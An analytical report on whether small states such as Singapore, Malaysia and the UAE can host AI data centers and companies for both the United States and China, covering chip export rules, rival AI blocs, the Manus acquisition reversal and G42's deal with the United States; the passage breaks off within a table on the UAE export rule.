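# Can small states stay neutral hosts in the AI rivalry between the United States and China?

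## What a neutral host is, and what the rivals need from one

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and both look abroad for some mix of sites, electricity, money, customers and places to meet. A host state is a country with AI data centers, AI companies, talks or inspectors on its territory. Many small countries want to be hosts, some of them for both rivals at once. Governments in Southeast Asia, Central Asia and the Gulf now face the practical question of whether they can host both or whether one rival will eventually force them to choose.

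The question became more pressing on November 16, 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an export rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that most exporters now need a license (government permission, often with conditions on who may use the goods) to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to any data center that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China. Five days later Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said at the end of a visit to China that his country wants to stay open to both American and Chinese technology. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) also reports that Wong thinks some split may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas. This is a large concession, because AI chips are among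 the most sensitive and high-end technologies.

American officials have sent Singapore a mixed message. The US government put it on a list of countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, the sending of controlled goods to a user or country other than the declared one. Two weeks later Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, said that Washington wants Singapore to set the standard for trusted AI data centers. Helberg said that "knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question" (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*), and the other half is who can use it remotely.

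Both rivals also have groups that countries can join. The United States leads Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for AI, chips and minerals. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's counterpart, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) quotes a former Kazakh diplomat as saying "Everyone is hedging." It also quotes the US State Department, which holds that a country can't be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while substantively taking part in a rival project.

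### Compute, and who supplies it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both happen mostly on specialized processors called AI chips, the best known of which are Nvidia's. A server holds several chips, and a data center holds thousands of servers with their power and cooling equipment. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, which need the largest clusters of chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity. The largest planned sites will draw gigawatts, and one gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

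All this hardware depends on very few companies. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the leading chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their circuits. China makes its own AI chips, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its production at 1 to 4 percent of the American figure in 2025 and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. According to a United Nations scientific panel, whose report Tanner and colleagues summarize, roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States, 15 percent is in China, and the remaining 10 percent is elsewhere.

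Computing equipment, mainly chips, makes up about four-fifths of the upfront cost of a current AI data center. This equipment costs much the same everywhere, and a small state can't make it. The host provides the land, buildings and electrical systems that make up the other fifth, along with a power supply and a government that can get the data center running quickly.

### What each rival looks for abroad

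American companies mainly need a host where they can build quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. They found that a one-year delay would cost an American facility about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value, while doubling its electricity price would cost about $441 million. A host that can connect a site to power quickly is therefore worth more to a developer than one with cheap power. The typical project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

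Those are estimates from public data, and the baseline leaves out the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. If they are roughly right, the United States needs foreign sites, but not desperately, because it is already nearly the fastest place to build. In the model, though, one more year of delay drops it from second place to fifth. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes slow grid connections in some regions, county-level bans on new data centers that are already in force, and state legislatures working on wider ones. A small country's appeal to American developers may therefore depend on local zoning decisions in the United States.

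Companies have other reasons to go abroad. Inference works better close to users because the data has less distance to travel, whereas training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. A well-connected place near many customers can therefore compete for inference and a remote one with cheap gas for training, though a few places can offer both. GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* attributes Trinidad and Tobago's appeal to its natural gas and the undersea cables that meet there. In the Gulf states, sovereign wealth funds can pay for infrastructure that developers would otherwise finance with private capital. The think tank CNAS (2025) argues that the US government also has a strategic reason to want American compute all over the world, because it can crowd out Chinese technology and bring influence over the rules for its use.

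China's position is nearly the reverse. It lacks chips but has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly produce, in the judgment of Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Chinese companies have got around the shortage by training models in data centers in countries like Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). They rent chips there and use them over a network, without owning them or bringing them into China. The November rule targets this remote access.

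The same building in Malaysia gives an American company a site it could have found at home with more delay and expense, but it gives a Chinese company the use of hardware that American law keeps out of China. Access to that hardware is what Chinese firms most want from a host, and the US government can withhold the hardware from the host, however well-meaning or even-handed the host is.

China wants other things from small states that they can provide without American permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Chan and Tang that Beijing has to court third countries because it is building a coalition, while Washington already has a network of allies. China has put official grants and loans into projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. It also wants customers for its models, which are cheaper than American ones and often free to download.

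Both rivals' companies want offices and staff in a convenient place. Ang's *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (2026) quotes one explanation for having people in Singapore: "it's where conversations are happening." The evidence for more specific motives is thinner. In Milli Chronicle's *Singapore emerges as neutral AI hub amid intensifying US-China tech rivalry* (2026), executives and analysts say that Chinese startups go to Singapore to reassure foreign clients that Beijing can't reach their intellectual property, and that American firms go because visa rules at home have made it harder to hire foreigners. Both motives are plausible, but no one in the article quantifies either.

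A neutral host can also provide a place to meet, as Geneva did in July 2026, when all 193 UN member states met for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The American and Chinese leaders met on each other's soil twice in 2026, so a neutral venue for ordinary talks is convenient but not essential. It would matter more for tasks that neither side would let the other do alone, such as verification, which means checking whether a party does what it declared or promised.

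Hosting may also give a small state bargaining power. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that small states are exposed to coercion because they depend on larger ones for security, markets and technology. By becoming hard to replace in the AI supply chain, it argues, they can give larger states more to lose from coercing them. Brookings treats this leverage as a risk to the United States, since moving data centers out of a difficult host country would be slow and expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare such hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, arguing that even a single-digit share of the world's compute could do real damage if its hosts could credibly threaten to take it offline.

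The comparison with oil exporters probably overstates small hosts' power. An oil exporter owns its oil, but most hosts own neither the chips nor the models that run on them, and operators replace the chips every three to six years. A host that switched off a foreign company's data center during a dispute would hurt the company immediately, but the host would then have to seek the next generation of chips from the same few suppliers, under the same American licenses.

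### Four things called neutrality

People use the word "neutral" for at least four different things, and a country can have any one of them without the rest.

Legal neutrality applies only to armed conflicts between states. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Neutrality* (2026) lists a neutral state's main duties: it must take no part in the war, give the warring parties no military support, deny them the use of its territory, and treat them equally where private companies export military equipment. In return, the warring parties must not violate its territory. The United States and China are not at war, so a country that stays out of their AI rivalry currently has no duties or protection under the law of neutrality. A country with allies can also be neutral. The United States declared neutrality in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Clarity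 and guidance on neutrality policy* (2022).

Diplomatic non-alignment is a peacetime policy of joining neither camp. In *Actively Choosing Not to Choose*, Kuik (2026) argues that a non-aligned government can take positions, such as condemning an invasion or defending a principle of international law, without taking sides. Malaysia, which moved from an alliance with Britain to non-alignment, is a good example, but its commercial freedom is less secure. In *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0*, Kuik (2026) warns that a trade agreement Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 contains "poison pill" provisions that may let Washington keep it from forging close ties with China.

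Commercial openness means doing business with both sides, and it can coexist with a firm alliance. Japan aligns closely with the United States on security and advanced chips, but a Kyoto professor told Chan and Tang that the country will not reject cheaper Chinese AI models for lower-risk uses.

Impartial service means hosting talks or inspections, or carrying messages, in ways that both sides accept as fair. Diplomats call much of this "good offices". Switzerland has long offered good offices alongside its neutrality. But the Swiss Federal Council concedes that neutrality is no longer an absolute requirement for offering them, and that strong powers and international organizations can do so too. The UN will hold the second session of its AI dialogue in New York in May 2027, on the territory of one of the two rivals.

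Confusing these kinds of neutrality leads to bad predictions. RSIS notes that Singapore has earned the nickname "Digital Switzerland", but Singapore's claim to neutrality in AI rests on business with both sides, which an American export rule can reduce overnight. Swiss neutrality rests on a legal status and a record of service that an export rule doesn't affect. It doesn't guarantee equal treatment in trade, though, since Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions against Russia over Ukraine while remaining legally neutral in the war.

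### Hedging

Most of these countries hedge rather than stay strictly neutral. They keep useful ties with both rivals so that they can survive a break with one. An ally picks a side and counts on its protection, while a neutral treats both sides alike. A hedger can lean quite far toward one side, or toward different sides on different matters, as long as it keeps a fallback. Kuik describes hedging as a middle course of mixed and mutually counteracting policies, and observes that governments seldom announce it.

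Scholars don't agree on where hedging stops, and Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) call its meaning "deeply contested". *Spatiotemporal evolution of hedging effects in Asia-Pacific countries amid Sino-US competition* cites Evelyn Goh's definition of hedging as what states do when they can't settle on a more straightforward course, such as neutrality. But Kuik calls Malaysia's neutrality "quintessentially a hedging policy". The disagreement matters for a host state because the rivals can plan around neutrality if it is a settled commitment. If it is a form of insurance, they have to ask what would make the host give it up.

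Kuik argues that small powers should refuse to take sides until they face an unambiguous threat and have an ally they can rely on. Without a threat they have no need to choose, and choosing without a reliable ally brings entrapment or abandonment. The argument comes from military and diplomatic alignment and fits compute imperfectly. The pressure on a host state is mostly about supply, and a country may have to take a side on chips because one side sells better ones, even if nothing threatens its territory.

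### Four answers, and what divides them

A small state can try to serve both rivals by welcoming companies and technology from each bloc, enforcing the rules that apply, and relying on being useful to everyone. Singapore and some of its neighbors come closest to this. The Gulf states have gone further toward taking a side by accepting American conditions in return for American chips, though they keep what Chinese ties they can. Switzerland suggests a more modest role, hosting talks and perhaps inspectors while leaving most of the computing to others.

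India relies on its size. It is not a small state, but it is a useful comparison. Kuik classes large countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria with small ones because they too lack the power to shape the international system as a whole. India shares some of their dependence, since it also needs foreign chips, but it has well over a billion potential customers, and its government can trade access to that market for better terms. If India gets terms that Singapore can't, size is a likely explanation. If it faces the same American conditions, the cause is dependence on foreign chips, and being small is less of a disadvantage than a small state might suppose.

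Whether a host can serve both sides depends on how far American export rules reach into its territory, and on whether it can find out where chips go and who is using them. If a country takes a side, foreign companies may keep control of the data centers on its soil, and those data centers may be attacked. Brookings recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East in March 2026. A country that hosts inspectors avoids most of these problems, but there must be something at a site that the inspectors can usefully check, and the United States and China must both believe what they report.

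## The case for serving both blocs: Singapore and its neighbors

Singapore comes closest to serving both rivals, and its leaders defend the policy mainly by citing the country's reputation. Ang quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong telling a conference in July 2025 that some people find Singapore boring, but that its stability and reliability are "intangible assets that others would die to have." The trade ministry's *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* is more specific, attributing the country's standing as a business hub to the rule of law, zero tolerance for corruption, transparent regulation and openness.

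Companies from both rivals want these things. Chinese startups want to reassure their foreign clients. Milli Chronicle cites Kerry Goh, chief executive of Kamet Capital, who thinks a move to Singapore gives those clients "comfort" because local law then governs the data and intellectual property. An American company that sells across Asia wants enforceable contracts and nearby customers. The same courts and regulators serve both, and neither side gets better service by driving the other out. If Singapore expelled one side's companies under pressure, the other side's companies would have to worry about being expelled next. On this argument, both governments have a selfish reason to leave Singapore open to both sides, so it doesn't have to rely on their goodwill.

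Joseph Liow, dean of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, thinks the country has "no choice" but to commit further to its identity as a trusted, neutral hub, which he calls its "value proposition" to American and Chinese investors (Low, 2026, *Singapore has no choice but to double down on trusted-hub status*).

Singapore's ministers also make claims about what the two powers intend. In July the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that neither power was forcing the members of ASEAN, the association of 11 Southeast Asian states, to choose sides (AsiaOne, 2026, *US, China not forcing Asean to choose sides*). In November the prime minister said that Singapore could "make a good living" in a multipolar world as long as the United States and China don't collide, and that he doesn't expect them to (Low, 2026, *Singapore can 'make a good living' in a multipolar world*).

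The argument holds as long as both governments care about what their companies earn in Singapore. It weakens when either government cares more about keeping a technology from the other, which can happen well short of a collision.

### What Singapore hosts

The big published investments in Singapore come from American companies. According to RSIS, Amazon Web Services is investing an additional 12 billion Singapore dollars (about US$9.4 billion) by 2028, and Google has committed more than US$850 million. OpenAI opened a regional office in 2024. In May 2026 it committed 300 million Singapore dollars (US$234 million) to the local AI industry and announced its first applied AI lab outside the United States. Google DeepMind has also set up an applied lab. By June 2026, Anthropic was advertising jobs there in finance, product support and economic research.

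Fewer figures are available for the Chinese side, but Chinese companies are also active in Singapore. Huawei has had a cloud and AI lab there since 2019. Tencent has increased its investment, and Ang reports that Chinese technology giants offer people with doctorates in AI between $150,000 and $273,000 a year to work there. Singapore's data centers house cloud equipment for Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, China Telecom and Alibaba, according to EDB, the government board that promotes Singapore to investors. American and Chinese investors also fund Singapore's leading startups.

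Some Chinese companies have another reason to come. Gunja Gargeshwari, an executive at the Israeli data company Bright Data, told Ang that researchers at some of its Chinese customers can't leave China without telling the government. Those companies therefore need an office abroad with local staff. This is one supplier's account, but Milli Chronicle also mentions reported Chinese limits on the movement of AI staff.

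The government spends money to attract all these firms. In January 2026 it put 1 billion Singapore dollars into AI infrastructure and skills, and it plans to open an industrial park for AI startups, with housing, in 2028. It approves some work passes within days and gives tax benefits to companies that register intellectual property in the country.

Much of these companies' work in Singapore is selling finished AI systems and adapting them to customers' needs. OpenAI, for example, wants to base engineers there who work inside its customers' organizations. Both governments probably find this easier to tolerate than the training of frontier models. Selling and adapting systems also suits a city with little spare land or power.

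Outside the most sensitive technologies, the two sides already operate alongside each other. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide run commercial trials of self-driving vehicles in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a ride-hailing service in 2028. Singapore has also tried to make it cheaper for companies to follow both countries' expectations about safe AI. Yew reports that Singapore's media regulator and a Chinese state research academy have compared their AI governance frameworks point by point, so that companies working in both markets can avoid duplicate compliance work. Singapore has similarly compared its own testing framework with the main American one, and a small state can do this kind of work without advanced chips.

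### The sale of Manus, and its reversal

The hardest test of the policy so far involved Manus, a Chinese-founded startup that makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing code. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* traces its history. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in Beijing in April 2022, reportedly built the early version. The founders' group set up a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., around 2023. Manus launched as an invitation-only product on March 6, 2025, and attracted enormous attention. Within about two months, the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and one of its partners joined the board.

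In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Ang says it did so to avoid Western regulatory scrutiny and get better access to global capital. Accounts of what happened to the rest of the staff conflict. Chambers cites media reports that most of the employees in China moved too, while 宋 (2026), in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期*, writes that the company laid off most of a Chinese team of about 120. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes a "complete offshore restructuring" in which the owners dissolved the original Chinese entity and replaced it with a new Cayman Islands and Singapore holding structure.

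On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook, and would keep operating from Singapore. The parties never disclosed the acquisition price, but press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Singapore's law did little to hinder the deal. Companies there decide for themselves whether to notify the competition authority of a merger, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* (2026).

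China's Ministry of Commerce said on January 8 that it would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports, outbound investment, data transfers and acquisitions. On April 27 the office in China's main economic planning agency that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons and, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) points out, did not name Meta. Chinese law allows no appeal against such a decision.

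Meta and Manus then unwound the deal. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). On August 11, Manus said that it would become independent again and would delete data that some users had generated since the day it announced the sale (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). The founders took back the leadership on September 1. Market sources told the Chinese business outlet Caixin that earlier shareholders, including Tencent and the Chinese investment firms ZhenFund and HongShan, had bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion (Caixin, *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵*, 2026).

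### How China reached a company in Singapore

On paper an American company had bought a Singaporean one, so it isn't obvious why China had any say. Chambers reconstructs the likely legal basis. China's Foreign Investment Law covers foreign investments made in China "directly or indirectly", and the security review rules apply when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies. The regulators could therefore treat the purchase of the Singapore company as an indirect investment in something that had started in Beijing. The wording of the order fits this reading, because it prohibits foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" without mentioning a particular company or shares. But the regulators have published no reasoning, so this reconstruction is an informed guess.

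Other startups need to know how much connection to China would expose them to a similar order. Ang attributes the outcome to the company's continued footprint in China, which would be mildly reassuring, since a more careful company could remove its footprint. The American law firm O'Melveny reads the order more broadly. In its view, moving abroad doesn't exempt a company if its core technology, founders or research facilities come from mainland China or keep connections there. If origin alone is enough, no restructuring can help.

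Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer at the firm Rödl who works on China, expects any China-founded AI startup that tries to sell itself to an American buyer to face intense scrutiny, wherever it is based. He may well be right, but one unexplained sentence is little evidence for such a broad conclusion. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), the order is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021. With only one case, nobody outside the Chinese government knows which deals it would block. A founder choosing a headquarters or an American company considering a purchase still has to plan as if Wiendieck is right.

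As far as the public record shows, the Chinese government didn't stop Manus from taking American venture capital, moving to Singapore or serving customers around the world. It stepped in when an American technology giant was about to own the whole company. Singapore can therefore still host Chinese-founded AI companies, but it is an unreliable route to American ownership. Chambers compares the order to the American government's review of TikTok, in which the US used similar powers in the opposite direction.

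The case also weakens the "comfort" that a Singapore address gives foreign clients. The order showed that Chinese officials can decide who may own a company like Manus that keeps its technology and customers' data in Singapore, although the order didn't hand either to the Chinese state.

Singapore's response was mild. According to a Caixin headline from July 2026, its position is that the affair broke no local law and that Singapore respects other countries' security concerns. In its written reply on foreign overreach, MTI insists that a state violates Singapore's sovereignty if it enforces its laws there without consent. It also accepts that foreign laws may affect companies based in Singapore, and it expects those companies to obey the laws of every place where they operate. The Manus order never tested the sovereignty principle, because the parties carried out the order themselves and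 no Chinese official had to enforce anything in Singapore. Singapore's courts can do little for a company that decides it can't risk defying Beijing.

### Pressure from the American side

The US government has shown that it can interrupt the arrangement as well. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to US nationals, and later lifted the order (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026, *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI*). Anthropic was advertising jobs in Singapore that month, so for a short time a company could be expanding in the country while most people there had no legal access to its best products.

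The November rule on chip exports is more lasting, and Singapore has responded by cooperating. According to *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, a parliamentary answer from the home affairs ministry (MHA), Singapore's formal position is that it investigates only breaches of its own laws and doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account. But the prime minister has now said that the government can facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use advanced chips, Garekar reports. Garekar also cites Helberg, the US undersecretary of state, as saying that multiple government agencies are scrutinizing chip exports. They are investigating, among other things, whether Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, illegally diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China.

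The offer of checks is consistent with MTI's promise to help foreign governments with investigations where Singaporean law allows it. Singapore also has its own reasons to cooperate, since the prime minister is concerned about companies that abuse Singapore's reputation. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warns that both powers could see the country as a grey zone for technology transfers. Refusing the checks would worsen that suspicion, and Singapore would probably lose chips. But allowing them helps one rival police the other's access to computing, which makes serving both harder than it was when neither asked for this kind of help.

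### Malaysia and the states that stayed out

Only two ASEAN members, Singapore and the Philippines, had joined the American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica by September 2026. Joining was controversial in the Philippines, where people marched against the group in Manila in August. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which all do substantial business with both the American and Chinese technology industries, stayed out.

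Malaysia makes the most explicit claim to neutrality. Wong, Babic and Ilovski report that its former trade minister defined neutrality to include getting chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. This is closer to equal treatment than anything Singapore has promised, and Malaysia has more at stake in the hardware business. It does 13 percent of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, and electrical and electronic goods make up 44.3 percent of its exports. It also has a severe shortage of skilled people. It needs about 50,000 engineers, but its universities produce about 5,000 a year. The trade agreement it signed with the United States in October 2025 may limit its freedom further.

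Indonesia contributes land and power and lets foreign companies bring the rest. On the island of Batam, the Australian company Firmus is to operate a 360-megawatt campus with 170,000 Nvidia chips, starting in early 2027. The campus's co-developer, DayOne, is headquartered in Singapore. Thailand has an established electronics and electric vehicle industry in which Chinese companies play a large part.

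Wong, Babic and Ilovski argue that ASEAN countries can draw on both the American and Chinese AI ecosystems "to a surprising degree" and should resist American calls for allegiance. Their reasons include the lower cost of Chinese models and the risk, illustrated by the June order against Anthropic, that a country that depends entirely on American models can lose them overnight. They concede that some of the region's hedging has so far meant exploiting gaps in export controls, and they want governments to build more skills and energy supply of their own.

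The advice is sound for models but weaker for chips. It came out in September, two months before the US government put Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand on the same license list as Singapore. Any chips for Batam that hadn't shipped before that change will probably need American permission. Staying out of Pax Silica did not protect these countries' supply. Malaysia can still buy from Huawei, but China makes so few AI chips that Huawei is a poor substitute for Nvidia at this scale.

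Joining Pax Silica didn't protect Singapore's supply either. The list includes one member and three nonmembers from the region, which suggests that American officials focused on where chips leak and paid little attention to membership. Membership may still help when a company applies for a license. But Helberg promised "trustworthy entities" continued access, and an entity can be a single company. If the US government judges companies one at a time, a well-run data center in Malaysia might get chips as easily as one in Singapore.

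Singapore's digital ministry confirmed in September that ASEAN had taken no position on Pax Silica or its Chinese counterpart, the World AI Cooperation Organization. A common position might give the region more bargaining power, but each government is negotiating alone, often while competing with its neighbors for the same data centers.

### Whether a member can be neutral

Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025, along with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Its digital ministry emphasized at the time that the declaration was non-binding (MDDI, 2025). When a member of parliament asked the following month what Singapore was contributing, the ministry answered that it cooperates with international partners "on the basis of mutual benefit" and listed no specific contributions or targets (MDDI, 2026).

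The most direct explanation came on September 9, after another member asked how Singapore positions itself between the two groups. The minister, Josephine Teo, disclosed that Singapore had received an invitation to the Chinese-led organization and would consider it alongside its other engagements with China. She called it "less meaningful to make one-to-one comparisons between individual initiatives" and said the overall relationship with each partner is what matters (MDDI, 2026). Singapore holds a regular dialogue on cybersecurity with the United States and one on digital policy with China, and Teo sits on a UN-backed AI commission that has members from both countries.

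This answer is reasonable only as long as the group's leader also treats membership as one engagement among many. Helberg did so in January 2026, when he rejected any "purity test" for members that work with China. But by August the State Department had drafted a letter to partners that called a signature "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment", according to CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). The department declined to comment on the letter and may never have sent it.

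If neutrality means treating both sides alike, a country that belongs to only one side's group isn't neutral about supply chains. It can still be open to business from both, and Singapore clearly is. Singapore's leaders seem aware of the difference, because they tend to call the country "trusted" or "open" and leave the word "neutral" to academics and journalists. That is a more modest promise, since a government can earn trust by applying clear rules predictably, even if some of those rules suit one rival better. The defense minister, Chan Chun Sing, was blunter in September, saying that Singapore "always chooses Singapore's side" (Yeo, 2026, *Singapore ‘always chooses Singapore’s side’ amid US-China rivalry*).

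The Chinese invitation will make this position harder to maintain. If Singapore accepts, it can more credibly claim to be even-handed, and it will find out whether American officials meant what they wrote in the draft. If it declines, it can keep its Chinese companies and its dialogue with Beijing, but it will have joined only the American side's group.

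## The case for taking a side in return for chips: the Gulf states

Singapore's approach works only while both rivals put up with a host that serves the other. The Gulf states, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE), have bet that siding with the United States is a better way to get chips. Only American companies can sell advanced AI chips in large numbers, since China is short of its own. A host therefore loses little by giving up Chinese hardware, and may lose its entire American supply by keeping it. On this argument, a host should still keep as much ordinary trade with China as the United States will tolerate.

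Emirati officials say openly that they have chosen a side. Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that the country is "all in on the United States" when it comes to AI.

The bargain has American supporters too. Combs (2026), in *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*, reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, thinks letting the UAE buy powerful chips was a turning point in making American technology a dominant standard. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, explains that the UAE and Saudi Arabia became early partners because they have state money to invest, centralized governments, urgent geopolitical reasons to act and commercial appeal to American firms. Few small states have all of these, so many may be unable to copy the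 bargain even if it works for Abu Dhabi.

### From Huawei to Microsoft

The UAE's AI plans depend largely on G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centers and AI systems. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 began with close ties to China. Huawei supplied it with servers and other data center equipment, according to Fortune (2023), and G42's investment arm held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

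Il Foglio recounts a Financial Times report about a 2022 US intelligence assessment, which concluded that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that China then used to improve two air-to-air missiles. G42 calls the allegation "false and defamatory". The assessment isn't public, so outsiders can't verify its conclusion. Because of G42's ties to China, the Biden administration considered putting the company on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign companies named on it.

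G42 broke with its Chinese partners in late 2023. That December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, as Fortune reported. Xiao later said that G42 had also sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China (Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*). However, *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic minority on the US Senate's banking committee, cites Bloomberg reporting from July 2024 that Lunate, an investment firm also based in Abu Dhabi, had taken on G42's China fund.

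The reward came in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. G42 had by then removed its Huawei equipment, and it moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said the deal rested on a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments, and it gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

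The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* that G42 hoped to build 10 to 100 times more data center capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provided for. CSIS also found that Emirati officials accepted the security case for American export controls but resented how the US government applied them and the category it had put their country in.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and the wait for chips

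When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a joint AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to Il Foglio, it will cover 10 square miles and have room for 2.5 million AI processors. Its core is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The first 200 megawatts would give the UAE about as much computing capacity as OpenAI's site in Texas had at the end of 2025. Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

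The agreement did not deliver chips to G42 for some time. In October 2025 the US government approved sales to the UAE, but only to American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE had promised investments in the United States in return. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) lists what G42 was offering to get its own licenses:

- It used only Western hardware in its data centers, to avoid Chinese back doors.
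- It encrypted the computing equipment and kept it physically separate from the cooling systems and security cameras, which attackers might otherwise use as a way in.
- It screened customers, workers and visitors, and did not allow Chinese nationals to work there.
- It monitored computing loads in real time, partly to notice a customer training a model large enough to raise security concerns.

Semafor reported that these measures already met industry standards, so G42 had few improvements left to offer. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department finally authorized G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of G42's yearly share under the preliminary agreement.

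G42 next offered to let the US government see more of how its data centers used American chips. In February 2026 it announced plans to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for the export and use of those chips, The National (2026) reported. Helberg, the US undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing that month that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". According to TNW, this system would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules.

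The common operating picture is probably not yet in place, although TNW's headline implies that it is. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) cites a State Department account of a meeting in late March, which said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the system. The department did say that G42 already had a separate secure environment running. It also promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", which leaves the United States to decide what counts as compliance.

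By the start of the summer, the plan was in trouble. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes Iranian attacks that made construction dangerous, fights inside the Trump administration that had stalled chip exports, and Emirati leaders increasingly frustrated with the United States.

### The rule of July 2026

The Commerce Department's export rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, took effect on July 10, 2026. It removes the UAE from two lists of countries of concern, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for missiles. It also adds the UAE to Country Group A:5, a list of partner countries that get favorable export treatment. The UAE is the first Arab state on that list, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

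The rule still requires licenses for AI chips going to the UAE, but it exempts a short list of approved buyers. Under the enforcement policy at the time, the Commerce Department generally didn't require licenses for AI chips going to A:5 countries, unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in a place such as China. Giving the UAE ordinary A:5 treatment would have let almost any buyer there get the chips without a license. Some of the approved buyers may also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a standing permission that covers many other controlled goods, including military items and some satellites.

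| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a license | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
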